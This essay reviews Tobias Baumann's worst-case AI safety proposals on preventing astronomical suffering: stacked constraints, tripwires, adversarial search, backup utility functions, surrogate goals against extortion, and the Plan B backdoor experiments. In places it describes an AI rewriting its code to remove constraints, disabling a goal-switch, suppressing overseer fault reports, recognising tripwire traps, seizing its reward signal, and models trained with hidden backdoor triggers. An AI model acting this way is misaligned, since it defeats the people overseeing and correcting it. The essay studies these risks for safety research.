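# Worst-case AI safety: Tobias Baumann's proposals for preventing the worst outcomes of advanced AI

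## The argument for working on the worst outcomes

Worst-case AI safety is technical research that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing suffering on a vast scale. Tobias Baumann (2018) named and argued for this research in a short July post, *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. Baumann studies how to reduce future suffering and later wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, a general introduction to the subject. When the post appeared, AI safety researchers worked almost exclusively on alignment, making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or humanity value. Baumann thought the field should also aim to prevent vast suffering.

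Baumann is concerned with s-risks, short for suffering risks. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor both worked at the Foundational Research Institute, a charity now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). They cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could one day colonise tens of millions of galaxies. With populations that large, a future could go well for nearly everyone and still contain more misery than all of history, because even a small unhappy fraction would be a vast number of minds.

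Lukas Gloor's later essay *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* explains that the original definition of s-risks seemed to cover even a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had occasional headaches. Readers took the label to mean that such a future ought to be prevented. Gloor and colleagues at CLR therefore added the condition that the suffering must also be significant relative to the future suffering we already expect. The drawback is that any s-risk people can do something about is now automatically a top priority for those who put suffering first, so the open question becomes whether any real scenario meets the definition.

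### How AI could bring one about

Two years before Baumann's post, Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) sorted the bad outcomes of advanced AI by how much control its developers had.

Sometimes the AI does what its developers intended, but their intentions were bad or careless. They might ignore the suffering of animals or of unfamiliar digital minds. They might be fanatics who want to punish an outgroup. They might give every living person, including sadists, a galaxy to run without rules. Gloor also describes a less obvious case, an AI that maximises only happiness. All else equal, it would avoid creating suffering, but it would tolerate a good deal of suffering if avoiding it used resources that could run more happy simulations. If it also cooperated with people who want to reduce suffering, it would still create some, but Gloor suggests, as a rough illustration, that it might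 avoid most of it while giving up no more than 15% of its happy simulations.

In a near miss, the AI is almost aligned, but the remaining error makes the outcome very bad. The developers knew the risks and tried to get things right. Suppose they give the AI a goal meant to describe human-like beings and the conditions that are good for them, but a programming mistake or a loophole makes those conditions bad. If the AI is a maximiser, it will fill as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures. Gloor adds cases in which the AI's values are sound but something else fundamental is faulty, such as its prior beliefs or its decision theory (the rules by which it chooses between actions).

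Uncontrolled AI, with goals that nobody intended, could also cause suffering. Its goals would probably have nothing to do with sentient beings, so any suffering would be a by-product. The AI might run fleets of robot workers and scientists whose internal processes can suffer. It might simulate the evolution of life in enough detail to contain sentient minds, or fight other AIs over resources. Gloor does not claim to know that such processes would suffer, but argues that an AI with no concern for suffering would run them for the slightest benefit.

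Gloor concludes from this that an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may cause less suffering than one that only wants to protect a single paperclip. The first has a use for every atom, so it may have few resources left for other projects, while the second can use the rest of the universe for research, simulations and defence. However, Gloor notes that the second might also be easier to bargain with. Near misses are different because the goal itself can include suffering, which the AI then produces in large quantities.

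### What Baumann proposed

Baumann contrasts alignment researchers, who ask how to build powerful agents that reliably pursue human values, with worst-case AI safety researchers, who ask how to build agents that reliably avoid s-risks. For the second task, he argues that an advanced AI should not create large amounts of suffering as a means to its other ends, and that conflicts among AIs, or between AIs and humans, should not escalate into disaster. To prevent such escalation, other agents should have no incentive to extort the AI by creating things it regards as terrible, and the AI should not make illegitimate threats of its own, or at least should not carry them out. Baumann considers these two conditions about equally important on the face of it.

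This breakdown covers Gloor's robot workers, simulations and wars, but not the universe full of miserable creatures. In that case, the AI creates the suffering as its goal, and nobody is making a threat. The broad definition includes such near misses, which worry Gloor most, but the detailed one leaves them out.

Worst-case AI safety overlaps with fail-safe AI, but Baumann distinguishes the two. A fail-safe measure limits the harm if alignment fails but doesn't prevent the failure. Some worst-case work fits that description, while other measures could help even if alignment succeeds. For example, a surrogate goal, which is a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what the AI really values, could protect an aligned AI. Fail-safe measures may also help people who care only about ordinary alignment, though Baumann doubts that they would be enough on their own, because an AI that is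 forbidden one harmful plan tends to find the closest plan that the ban does not cover.

Baumann also uses the term only for technical work. International cooperation to prevent arms races, moral advocacy and research on AI policy might all reduce s-risks, and he leaves open whether they would do more good than technical research.

Baumann argues that alignment may not be enough to prevent s-risks, because an AI under full human control could still cause one. But he sees alignment work and s-risk work as "complementary, not opposed", and thinks the best result would be an AI that is both controlled and designed with many precautions against suffering. He expects few serious tradeoffs, since engineers will design these systems from scratch. That seems a little optimistic. If the most efficient way to run a robot workforce involves suffering, someone would have to be willing to accept a less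 efficient design to avoid it.

### Importance

Baumann bases his argument on how important, tractable and neglected the problem is, the criteria that effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) use to compare causes.

The case for the importance of worst-case work starts from the premise, shared by alignment researchers, that advanced AI will probably transform the long-term future. Baumann says that, given this premise, the choice between alignment and worst-case work is mainly a moral one. People who put preventing severe suffering first will favour worst-case work, while those who see enormous value in a flourishing future will tend to favour alignment as the way to achieve it.

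Sotala and Gloor explain that a classical utilitarian treats good and bad as symmetrical, so 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. On this view, an empty universe is a colossal waste, an argument they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Even astronomical suffering may be acceptable if it makes a still larger amount of happiness possible. A classical utilitarian must under all circumstances avoid a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones, counting everyone who will ever live.

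Several intuitions support giving priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. One is that we should make existing people happy rather than create new happy people, since nobody is wronged by never coming into existence. Another is that no amount of pleasure can compensate for torture. A third, with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, is that happiness is just the absence of suffering. All three have drawbacks. Sotala and Gloor concede that philosophers have found it remarkably difficult to build an acceptable theory in which creating new people is morally neutral. They also concede that the versions that avoid this difficulty are more extreme, because they treat adding a life as neutral at best, and only if that life contains no suffering or frustrated preferences.

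One can give s-risks some weight without settling any of this. Gloor later pointed out that dystopia may be easier to build than utopia. Many people want a utopia to offer freedom, variety and contact with reality as well as pleasure, and a dystopia needs none of these. But Baumann's argument for making s-risks the top priority does need the moral premise.

The argument also needs a factual premise, because even an extremely bad outcome doesn't deserve attention if it will never happen. Baumann's post refers readers elsewhere for evidence on likelihood. In a later essay, Gloor says that early researchers took up s-risks because of how bad they could be in theory, not because they seemed especially likely or easy to prevent. The researchers then looked for ways s-risks might happen. Gloor acknowledges that this invites confirmation bias, since someone who searches hard for reasons to expect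 a disaster will usually find a few.

### Tractability

Baumann thinks it plausible that worst-case AI safety is somewhat easier than alignment. The reasoning comes from Gloor's report, which lists what a utopian outcome would require. The right people must build the first dominant AI, and they must have a satisfactory account of the right values and a way to program them into the machine. They may also need to get decision theory right and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. Avoiding a particular set of terrible outcomes requires less. The difference is larger if human values are complex and getting them slightly wrong ruins the result.

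The comparison assumes that someone can control what an advanced AI does. Baumann acknowledges that the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about how such an AI will behave, in which case it hardly matters how wide a range of outcomes would be acceptable. An instruction to avoid creating suffering is also only as good as our understanding of which computations suffer, and Gloor's report leaves open whether the robot workers it warns about would suffer.

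Baumann's later claim, that worst-case work is tractable, is weaker. It may be too early for useful research, and a slow, distributed transition to AI may leave little room for anyone to influence the result. Baumann replies that these worries apply equally to alignment, and concludes that worst-case work is "still at least as tractable". This follows only if no other worries apply to worst-case work alone, and Gloor later raised one. Someone who wants to prevent an s-risk has to foresee what happens after transformative AI exists, which is further ahead than an alignment researcher needs to look. Gloor writes that we have "only the brittlest of reasons" to think such foresight could work.

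Gloor nonetheless thinks the work can be done, because agents keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change. If researchers can shape how the next generation of AI systems makes decisions, they need not predict every situation those systems will face. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes worst-case work depend on knowing how these systems work internally, and Gloor admits that alignment researchers know more about this than the people who had specialised in s-risks. On balance, Baumann's claim of greater tractability looks unproven, because the goal of worst-case work is broader but also more distant.

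### Neglectedness

In 2018 hardly anyone worked on worst-case AI safety. Baumann rightly says that this proves little, because a field that will soon attract plenty of money and talent is not neglected in the relevant sense. The argument therefore depends on a forecast of who will fund each field. Companies will pay for alignment, since a powerful system that does not reliably do what its owner wants is of little economic use, but nobody will have a similar reason to pay for precautions against suffering. Worst-case work will not grow without help from altruists, so an extra person does more good there than in alignment.

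The first half of the forecast has held up well. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters*, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that DeepMind and other laboratories might now need their alignment researchers to make products safe to deploy. By December 2025, when Wiblin recorded another conversation with Shah, Shah was in charge of safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. But a company may only be interested in making what it can sell this year reliable, and that would not guarantee anything about systems more capable than any human.

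In *New book on s-risks*, Baumann still described the prevention of s-risks as somewhat neglected even among effective altruists, who are about as receptive an audience as the idea is likely to find. But the claim that there is no commercial incentive is probably too sweeping, because a firm whose AI negotiates on its behalf has a commercial reason to want an AI that rivals cannot extort. The forecast is most convincing for suffering that an AI creates as a means to other ends, because the victims are not customers and cannot complain.

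### Would alignment do the job anyway?

Baumann wrote that even if an aligned AI is less likely to cause s-risks, it would be a "striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce them. A reader objected in the comments that in computer science one general tool often serves unrelated purposes, and saw no reason why alignment should be different. Google uses the same algorithms to answer wildly different queries, for example, and a procedure that sorts numbers will sort words with trivial changes.

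Gloor replied that the coincidence was not obviously striking, and agreed that if most of the expected harm came from misaligned AI, people worried about s-risks should work on the top priorities in alignment. But Gloor did not think most of it did. Gloor argued that the worst failures would not arise if nobody had ever tried to align AI, because they come from systems that people have aligned well in some respects but not in others. Gloor therefore found it very unlikely that general alignment work would overlap completely with the work that effectively reduces s-risks.

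In a further reply to both points, apparently by Baumann, the writer accepts that alignment is general-purpose, in that one could align an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks, but expects that in practice people will align AI with "human values" or some economic aim. This seems to me the right answer to the Google comparison, since a search engine is only as useful as the query someone types. But it also means, as the writer partly concedes, that the remaining problem may no longer be technical. If the problem is which goals people choose, moral advocacy looks like the remedy, and Baumann's definition of worst-case AI safety excludes advocacy.

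The same reply gives reasons to doubt Gloor's claim about partial alignment. A completely misaligned AI is dangerous too. It might cause incidental s-risks, where suffering is a side effect of some other activity (Baumann 2018, *A typology of s-risks*), and it might come into conflict with aligned AIs. Some partially aligned designs may well be worse than either full alignment or none, but it is not obvious that alignment research makes those designs more common. Even if it did at first, further research might not. Suppose expected suffering rises as AI goes from unaligned to nearly aligned, and falls again as the last errors disappear. Then whether further alignment work does harm or good depends on whether we have already passed the peak.

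MichaelStJules (2021) raised a similar worry in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* Some futures in which AI drives humanity extinct would contain no astronomical suffering, because the AI has no use for conscious minds and nobody else is left who cares about them. Safety work that prevents such an extinction may replace a future without s-risks with one that has them. Anyone who values a flourishing future can easily accept this trade, but it is much harder to accept for someone who prioritizes reducing suffering.

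In a later essay, Gloor does not settle whether alignment research raises or lowers s-risk overall. He notes that AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruistic researcher stopped. This is Baumann's market forecast, used here to suggest that any near misses would happen with or without those researchers. Gloor then argues that alignment's net effect on s-risks is probably smaller than that of measures aimed at s-risks directly, because the direction of alignment's effect is so uncertain. This holds for the expected effect, but the actual effect could be large either way. If a piece of work has a 60% chance of reducing suffering by a given amount and a 40% chance of adding as much, the expected benefit is a fifth of that amount. Estimates for targeted measures should also be discounted for the chance that they do not work.

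In the same 2018 comment, Gloor called most of the ideas in his own report inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the best alignment approaches, and said he disliked many of Baumann's for similar reasons. He preferred research on bargaining and threats, surrogate goals, and ways of using AI for a few decisive tasks before anyone tries to fully specify human values for it.

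## Fail-safe measures: limiting the harm when alignment fails

Engineers often use redundancy and fail-safe designs to make dangerous systems more reliable. Redundancy means duplicating an important component, so that a spare generator, for example, takes over when the main power supply breaks down. A fail-safe design limits the damage from a particular kind of failure, as a sprinkler system does in a fire. Baumann drew on both in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, his list of technical ideas. He offered the list as a first step, said that most of the ideas were not original, and warned that many or even all of them might be infeasible.

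Baumann credited the general approach to Gloor's 2016 report. The report's original subtitle suggested that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention", while a later version is "in favor of" them. Some of the proposals concern which safety problems to solve first. Researchers could compare different ways of giving an AI its values and work on the one that would do least harm if it went wrong. They could also concentrate on whichever kind of AI would be worst if it escaped control. Gloor's main candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain as much reward as possible. A clever system might seize control of its own reward signal and then colonise space to protect it. Like the paperclip protector, it would have plenty of resources left over for research and simulations that might involve suffering.

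Gloor's other proposals, which he called "graceful fails", are fail-safe measures in Baumann's sense. Gloor thought developers who already worried about safety would be fairly open to such precautions. A project that saw no danger would be harder to persuade.

### Stacking imperfect constraints

Baumann's most general suggestion is to place many constraints on an AI in the hope that at least one will hold. Designers might hard-code a rule against creating large amounts of suffering, or put a strong penalty for suffering into the AI's reward function. A separate neural network might detect actions that would lead to suffering and shut the system down. The AI might also need human approval before doing anything associated with suffering, such as creating new sentient beings.

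Baumann says that a ban is probably a poor way to align an AI, since the AI's way around it is unlikely to be what people want. But a ban can still prevent an s-risk if the AI's substitute plan involves much less suffering. Suppose a ban stops an AI from simulating millions of people in detail to learn how humans behave. If the AI uses crude statistical models instead, it is no closer to sharing human values, but there are no simulated people to suffer.

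It might also turn to simulated animals, or to minds just different enough from human ones to escape the rule. Baumann says only that the substitute will "hopefully" be less dangerous. Much depends on how broad the rule is, and a broad rule is harder to write precisely.

Combining constraints helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of five constraints has a 50% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all five will fail only about 3% of the time. But an AI clever enough to get round one may be clever enough to get round the rest, in which case five constraints are not much better than one.

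If there is no limit to how much the AI can gain from its other goals, a large enough gain will outweigh any finite penalty for suffering. Baumann therefore considers the penalty more promising when those gains are limited. Suppose the other goals are worth at most 100 points in total, and causing vast suffering loses the AI 101. The AI will never knowingly cause such suffering, but it may still risk it, because a certain gain of 2 points outweighs a 1% chance of losing 101. As an alternative, Baumann suggests having the AI decide like a parliament in which a faction opposed to suffering holds a large share of the votes, perhaps a majority.

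### Finding the danger in advance

Other ideas on the list would test an AI before anyone relies on it. A tripwire gives the AI an apparent opportunity to gain something by forbidden means, and shuts it down if it takes the opportunity. Baumann would choose temptations that relate to s-risks, such as a large gain that causes vast suffering as a side effect, or a chance to gain power through extortion. He calls the method "rather flaky", because a superintelligent AI might recognise any trap that humans could design, and so pass the test without being harmless.

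Adversarial search, an idea Baumann takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses one AI to look for situations in which another would behave catastrophically. Baumann would use it to find situations that lead to s-risks. Developers would use any such situations in the next round of training, and would treat a search that found none as some evidence of safety. Baumann notes that this works best if the searching AI is more capable than the one being tested. That is a serious restriction, because the most capable AI is the one that most needs testing, and there is no stronger AI to test it.

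Baumann also describes a debate between copies of an advanced AI. Team A argues to a human judge that a plan is good, and Team B argues that it is flawed. He would add a Team C, which argues that carrying out the plan would be an s-risk. This seems sensible, because a plan can be cheap, legal and effective and still involve enormous suffering among beings that the other two teams have no reason to mention. He leaves open whether such a debate would be practical.

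Most of these measures require a machine that can recognise suffering, which would be easier with a technical definition. A programmer can't check for "a conscious experience of subjectively negative valence", the kind of philosophical description Baumann has in mind. In the meantime, he suggests studying how well existing systems detect suffering in images or text, and mentions one that researchers at Cambridge had built to assess pain in sheep. The robot workers in Gloor's scenarios, however, might not show their suffering outwardly as sheep do. Baumann would also like a formal definition of extortion, so that an AI could distinguish it from mutually beneficial trade, but he acknowledges that nobody has a rigorous one.

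Finally, developers could choose carefully the goals they give an AI during testing. If the AI unexpectedly escapes, it will not pursue human values, but a simple and harmless goal might at least keep it from creating astronomical suffering. Gloor had proposed "dummy goals" for the same purpose. A good dummy goal would be easy to program, interesting enough for researchers to measure their progress with it, and tolerable in its outcome if the AI suddenly became superintelligent. Baumann adds that the test environment might discourage the AI from modelling other minds, since an AI that models minds could mistreat the ones it simulates or work out how to extort real ones. But he says a test also has to be complex enough to show what the AI can do. An AI that never models other minds in testing may behave differently once it deals with people.

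### Backup utility functions

All the constraints give the AI a reason to remove them, for instance by rewriting its own code, because they limit how well it can achieve its goals. Baumann calls this the crux of the matter. He thinks the first line of defence should be to give the AI no reason to try, rather than to hope that it fails. He had no rigorous solution, but suggested building safety measures into the AI's goals themselves. The backup utility function is the most developed example on the list.

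In 2016, Gloor proposed giving an AI a "backup goal" that would take over if its main goal did not meet certain safety criteria. The backup would be simpler and less ambitious, and so less likely to lead to a very bad outcome. Gloor expected that it would be difficult to get people with different values to agree on the criteria, and to ensure that the backup took over when, and only when, it should.

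Baumann summarises a paper by Caspar Oesterheld on the subject. The second utility function should be cautious and concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes. It might, for example, make the AI averse to risk. Suppose two AIs are about to fight over some resources, and each has an even chance of winning everything. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity will turn down an offer of 40% and fight. If it values them by the square root of their quantity, the offer is worth about 0.63 to it and the fight only 0.5, so it will accept. Baumann concedes that such caution may not achieve the most value on average, but he regards this as typical of a backup, which can be safer without being the best goal.

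To see how the backup could avoid the problem of motive, first imagine that the designers keep it outside the AI. The AI pursues a goal U₁, and the designers have a switch that replaces U₁ with the cautious goal U₂. From the standpoint of U₁ the switch is a threat, because once someone presses it the AI will stop working towards U₁. The AI therefore has a reason to disable it. Oesterheld's alternative is to write both goals into a single function:

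U(outcome) = U₁(outcome) if the primary goal has not failed, and U₂(outcome) if it has.

An AI with this function pursues U₁ only if U₁ has not failed. If it has failed, U scores every outcome by U₂, so the AI gains nothing by continuing to pursue U₁. It also has no reason to delete the second half of the function, because its later actions would then score worse under its current function. Baumann says this "might avoid" the incentive to resist a shutdown or a change of goals.

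The condition for switching goals can give the AI a reason to manipulate it. Suppose the AI can achieve 100 points under U₁ but only 10 under U₂, and the primary goal, U₁, counts as having failed when a human overseer reports a fault. The AI then gains 90 points by preventing the report. If the scores were reversed, it would gain by provoking one. Designers could try to make both goals worth the same to the AI, but they would have to predict how well it could do under each. They could also choose a condition that the AI cannot influence, such as whether the programmers made a mistake when they wrote U₁, but someone would have to define a mistake precisely enough for a machine to identify it.

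Detecting that a utility function has failed may be especially hard in a near miss. If the designers misdescribed what is good for the creatures the AI makes, a test that uses the same description won't detect the error, so the test would need some independent sign of trouble. Baumann's open questions include how to tell when a utility function has failed and which simple goals would reliably prevent s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's version of *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* has no section on backup utility functions.

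### Too clumsy?

In a 2018 comment under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Gloor dismissed most of these ideas as clumsy without discussing them individually. The backup utility function shows why one might agree. Baumann states that it assumes an AI built as a general agent with a utility function, but today's language models acquire their behaviour through training. They contain no line of code specifying their goals to which a programmer could add a condition. The criticism applies less to adversarial search and detectors, which can work without access to a system's goals.

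Gloor said his preference for subjects such as threats and surrogate goals was tentative, but he expected work on them to be much more likely to reduce s-risks than other alignment research. A reader commenting on CLR's version of Baumann's list argued that people concerned with AI safety will have only a marginal influence on how AI develops, so they should find the simplest change that a large coalition could support. The reader suggested a "right-to-exit" but did not explain how it would work.

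### The Plan B experiments

Researchers can use language models to test the idea behind graceful fails. In a February talk called *Plan B*, Julian Stastny (2025) described experiments on whether training that cannot prevent a model's failures can still make them less severe. Stastny, then at CLR, mentioned s-risks as a motive but did not present the experiments as continuing Baumann's or Gloor's proposals.

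Stastny argued that some of a misaligned AI's traits may be easier to change than others, in reply to the objection that anyone who can influence such an AI might as well align it. A model might behave well in training only so that it can survive and pursue some other goal later. Almost any later goal would give it this reason to behave well, so training might change the goal's details without meeting resistance. The model probably also uses many of the same internal mechanisms for good and bad behaviour, so training the good behaviour could change the bad. Because researchers will be looking for signs of deception, a model might risk lying only about its most important goals.

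In the first experiment, Stastny trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a prompt contained a particular cue. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Stastny then trained the model, always without the cue, to answer ordinary requests in lower case. In a version where the model wrote out its reasoning, the backdoor survived completely, but about half of the meows were now in lower case, although the model had never produced lower-case meows before. In other versions, the extra training destroyed much or all of the backdoor. The model also now answered everything in lower case, which was an unwanted side effect.

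The main experiment used harmful requests, such as questions about making a bomb. Stastny's team tested three openly available models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small (about 22 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 32B. They first trained each model to give useful answers to such requests when the cue was present and to refuse otherwise. In a second stage, without the cue, they trained it to prefer a refusal to any answer, and a useless or misleading answer to a useful one. They included harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model would stay useful in general. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

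Another language model then rated how useful the answers to harmful requests were. After the first stage, answers given with the cue scored around 7.5 out of 10. Ordinary safety training, which taught only refusal, barely changed this score. Plan B training greatly reduced the number of highly harmful answers in all three models, though a few remained. It also noticeably affected some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. The models did about as well as before on two standard tests of general ability. However, they refused harmful requests less often, because the training sometimes rewarded a useless answer over a useful one. The extra answers were almost never useful, but Stastny said a company should test the method thoroughly for such effects before adopting it.

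### A duller explanation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested a control condition. The model would learn to rank refusals in German, instead of useless answers, between ordinary refusals and harmful answers. A refusal in German is no milder a failure than one in English, so if this also worked, the ranking of failures could not explain the result.

The German version did work at first, for a reason Stastny thought was "stupid". Training a model to write something it would otherwise hardly ever write can change its behaviour far beyond the examples. The team had used a single stock sentence in English for every refusal, so the model would hardly ever have switched to German, and training it to do so damaged the backdoor. When they replaced the stock sentence with more varied refusals written by Claude, the German version had less effect, although it still did better than ordinary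 safety training. Plan B did better still, fairly consistently across further models. The control conditions mostly made the models refuse more often when the cue was present, whereas Plan B mostly made their answers less useful.

This is reasonable evidence that the ranking had an effect of its own, but the backdoor may be a poor substitute for real misalignment. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later post that Stastny helped write, describes attempts to replicate the research that Plan B's backdoors were based on. Whether later training removed a backdoor depended on the model and on how the researchers had inserted the backdoor, and these factors sometimes had the opposite effect to the one originally found. Stastny's team also had not compared Plan B with standard methods for removing backdoors.

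The experiments also don't settle whether Plan B is a fail-safe measure or a form of alignment. One listener thought it might as well be Plan A, since a technique that stopped every harmful answer would simply be alignment. Stastny had some sympathy with this, but suggested that the cue might still make the model give advice on bombs, with training having changed what the model treats as advice. On that interpretation, the misaligned behaviour survives in a milder form, as a fail-safe measure requires.

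Later work supports the narrower claim that developers can influence how badly a model fails. In *Training with Honeypots* (2026), Pandey, Jin and colleagues created 5,000 answers that look harmful to automated judges but are of little practical use. One set of instructions for writing hate mail begins with finding invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. The researchers trained three models to favour such answers if their safeguards failed. On average, this reduced the number of successful attacks and made the remaining harmful-looking answers less useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also reports less severe mistakes after training a model to be as helpful as it safely can, instead of judging each request as safe or unsafe.

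All three projects deal with people who misuse a model, where the better failure is easy to identify, because a useless answer about bombs is safer than a useful one. It is much harder to say what a misaligned AI should be like. Stastny thought preventing spiteful or sadistic goals would be good, and also mentioned values with diminishing returns to resources and particular decision theories, but was very uncertain about which properties to aim for. Plan B tested none of these. Stastny suggested trying the method on spite in interactions between several agents, but had no plans to do so and has since joined Redwood Research. Stastny said the paper would be published soon, but it does not appear to have come out, and CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* does not mention the experiments.

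## Surrogate goals: redirecting threats to something harmless

Surrogate goals, which Gloor preferred to most of the fail-safe measures, are meant to protect an AI that other agents try to extort. An AI that controls a lot of money would be an obvious target. If it has also learned what people value, threatening to kill people might be the most effective way to extort it. If the AI refuses to pay and the extorter carries out the threat, the result is a catastrophe that may benefit nobody.

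Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, explains the idea with two characters. Alice wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore changes what she wants, and now also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. If her original utility function was U, her new one is

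U′ = U + V,

where V gives a very low score to any outcome in which the sphere exists. If V has enough weight, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

Alice may still pay, because she now really dreads the sphere. A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, so Bob can still become richer and more powerful by threatening her. But if Alice refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a useless platinum sphere instead of killing her.

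Baumann doubts that people could change their own goals like this, and thinks the approach is more realistic for AI systems. But he tentatively suggests that anger at the burning of a flag or a holy book may work as a surrogate goal for the success of a country or religion.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld, who also wrote the paper on backup utility functions, proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named it and published the first post on it in 2017. Oesterheld later generalised it to safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Baumann's post was a runner-up for the AI Alignment Prize, one of five entries out of more than 40 to receive $2,000, behind a first prize of $5,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano,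 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). The judges called adding fail-safes to an AI's utility function "a promising idea".

### What Alice gains

Some invented numbers illustrate the benefit. Suppose Bob demands 10 from Alice and threatens to kill her if she refuses. If he killed her, he would lose 5 and she would lose 100. Alice gives in 80% of the time, and Bob always carries out his threat when she doesn't. Her expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, and Bob's expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

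Now suppose Alice adopts the surrogate goal and gives in as often as before, and that making the sphere also costs Bob 5. Bob still expects to gain 7. By her original values, Alice now loses only the 8 she expects to pay, because the sphere does her no harm.

Since Bob expects 7 either way, he has no reason to resent the change, but he also has no reason to prefer the sphere. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which tries the idea on language models, suggests that the agent could also become less likely to give in to threats against its original goal. The drawback is that some threateners may ignore the surrogate, perhaps out of incompetence. If Alice gave in to death threats only 70% of the time and Bob went on making them, her expected loss would be 37 instead of 28.

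Alice could instead pay Bob a fixed sum to leave her alone, but she would have to estimate how much he could otherwise extort. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal needs no such estimate. Alice only has to respond to the new threat as she would have responded to the old one.

### Choosing a surrogate

An agent that changes its goals will usually do worse by its original ones, so the surrogate should hardly ever matter unless someone makes a threat. Platinum spheres of exactly 42.82 cm don't normally occur, so Alice can live as she did before. If she had chosen to prevent scratches on cars, she might spend her life guarding car parks. Baumann also suggests a dormant goal, which would make Alice dislike the sphere only if somebody creates it as a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell a threat from an offer of trade.

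Bob must also be unable to attack both goals with one act. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a threat to kill her would target both that goal and her life. Even with the sphere, Bob might threaten to make it and kill her as well, to put as much pressure on her as possible. Making her dread the sphere more than death would not rule this out. Baumann proposes that the sphere should become worse as it gets larger, without limit, so that Bob can add pressure by threatening a bigger sphere rather than her life. But Bob might then be able to demand more than Alice would have paid to save her life, which would make extortion more profitable.

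For this reason, among others, Baumann wants a surrogate to be threatener-neutral, meaning that it leaves threats exactly as attractive to the threatener as before. A surrogate can easily make threats more attractive. For example, death threats are illegal, but threats to make platinum spheres probably aren't. Making threats less attractive is also risky. If Alice commits herself never to give in, Bob loses income and may punish her to discourage others from making the same commitment. He would direct the punishment at her life, because that is what she cares about when she decides whether to change her goals. Baumann doesn't regard this as a decisive argument against such commitments, but he suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later commitments falls on the surrogate.

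Neutrality is also hard to maintain. Better mining could make platinum cheap, industry could use up the supply, and the difficulty of thwarting the surrogate goal may differ from one threatener to the next. Baumann proposes a rule that picks a different surrogate for each set of circumstances, so that thwarting it is always about as difficult as thwarting the original goal. He does not say how to write such a rule, but hopes that advanced AIs might work out the details.

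Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If he believes it wrongly, he will still threaten to make one, so pretending might be enough. But if he sees through the pretence, he will threaten her life. He may also threaten her life if she really has changed but he thinks she is pretending. In that case she is no worse off than before, because she still values her life and responds to the threat as she would have anyway. Once she dreads the sphere, however, she has a strong reason to keep this secret, so Baumann advises announcing the change before making it. Convincing others may be easier for an AI, because its developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start, and other AIs might be able to verify its goals by simulating it.

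With many agents, even choosing the sphere becomes difficult. Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, a threat to make one sphere puts pressure on only one person, so Bob may prefer to threaten Alice's life, which puts pressure on the whole family. But if people whose goals overlap only slightly share a surrogate, each may suffer from threats that would previously have targeted someone else. Baumann proposes a mapping that preserves the distances between goals, so that people with similar goals get similar surrogates. It is unclear how they would all settle on the same mapping, especially if they cannot communicate. Some might also do better by cheating, for example by choosing a rare surrogate that few threateners target.

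Baumann mentions a more ambitious version in which Alice's surrogate goal is to prevent something that is good by her original values. If Bob carried out his threat, the result would be good by those values. The goal would probably have to stay dormant until someone made a threat, because otherwise Alice would spend her time preventing good things. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle.

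### When Bob knows his own costs

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) describes two main obstacles, one of which is private information. The threatener may know things that make the original goal the better target, even though the victim thinks the surrogate is.

Suppose that making the sphere secretly costs Bob 8, not 5. If Alice gives in to either threat 80% of the time, Bob expects 7 from threatening her life but only 6.4 from threatening to make the sphere, so he threatens her life, and her expected loss is 28 again. To make the sphere threat at least as attractive to him, she would have to give in to it at least 5/6 of the time, and her expected loss would be about 8.33.

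Alice does much better by giving up an extra third of a point to avoid losing 28. But she doesn't know that Bob would lose 8 by carrying out his threat against the sphere, so she has to guess how much more often to give in. If she gives in 5/6 of the time and he would lose only 5, his expected gain rises from 7 to 7.5. The example also assumes that Bob always demands 10 and makes the same number of threats. If extorting Alice becomes more profitable, he may demand more, and others may start threatening her too.

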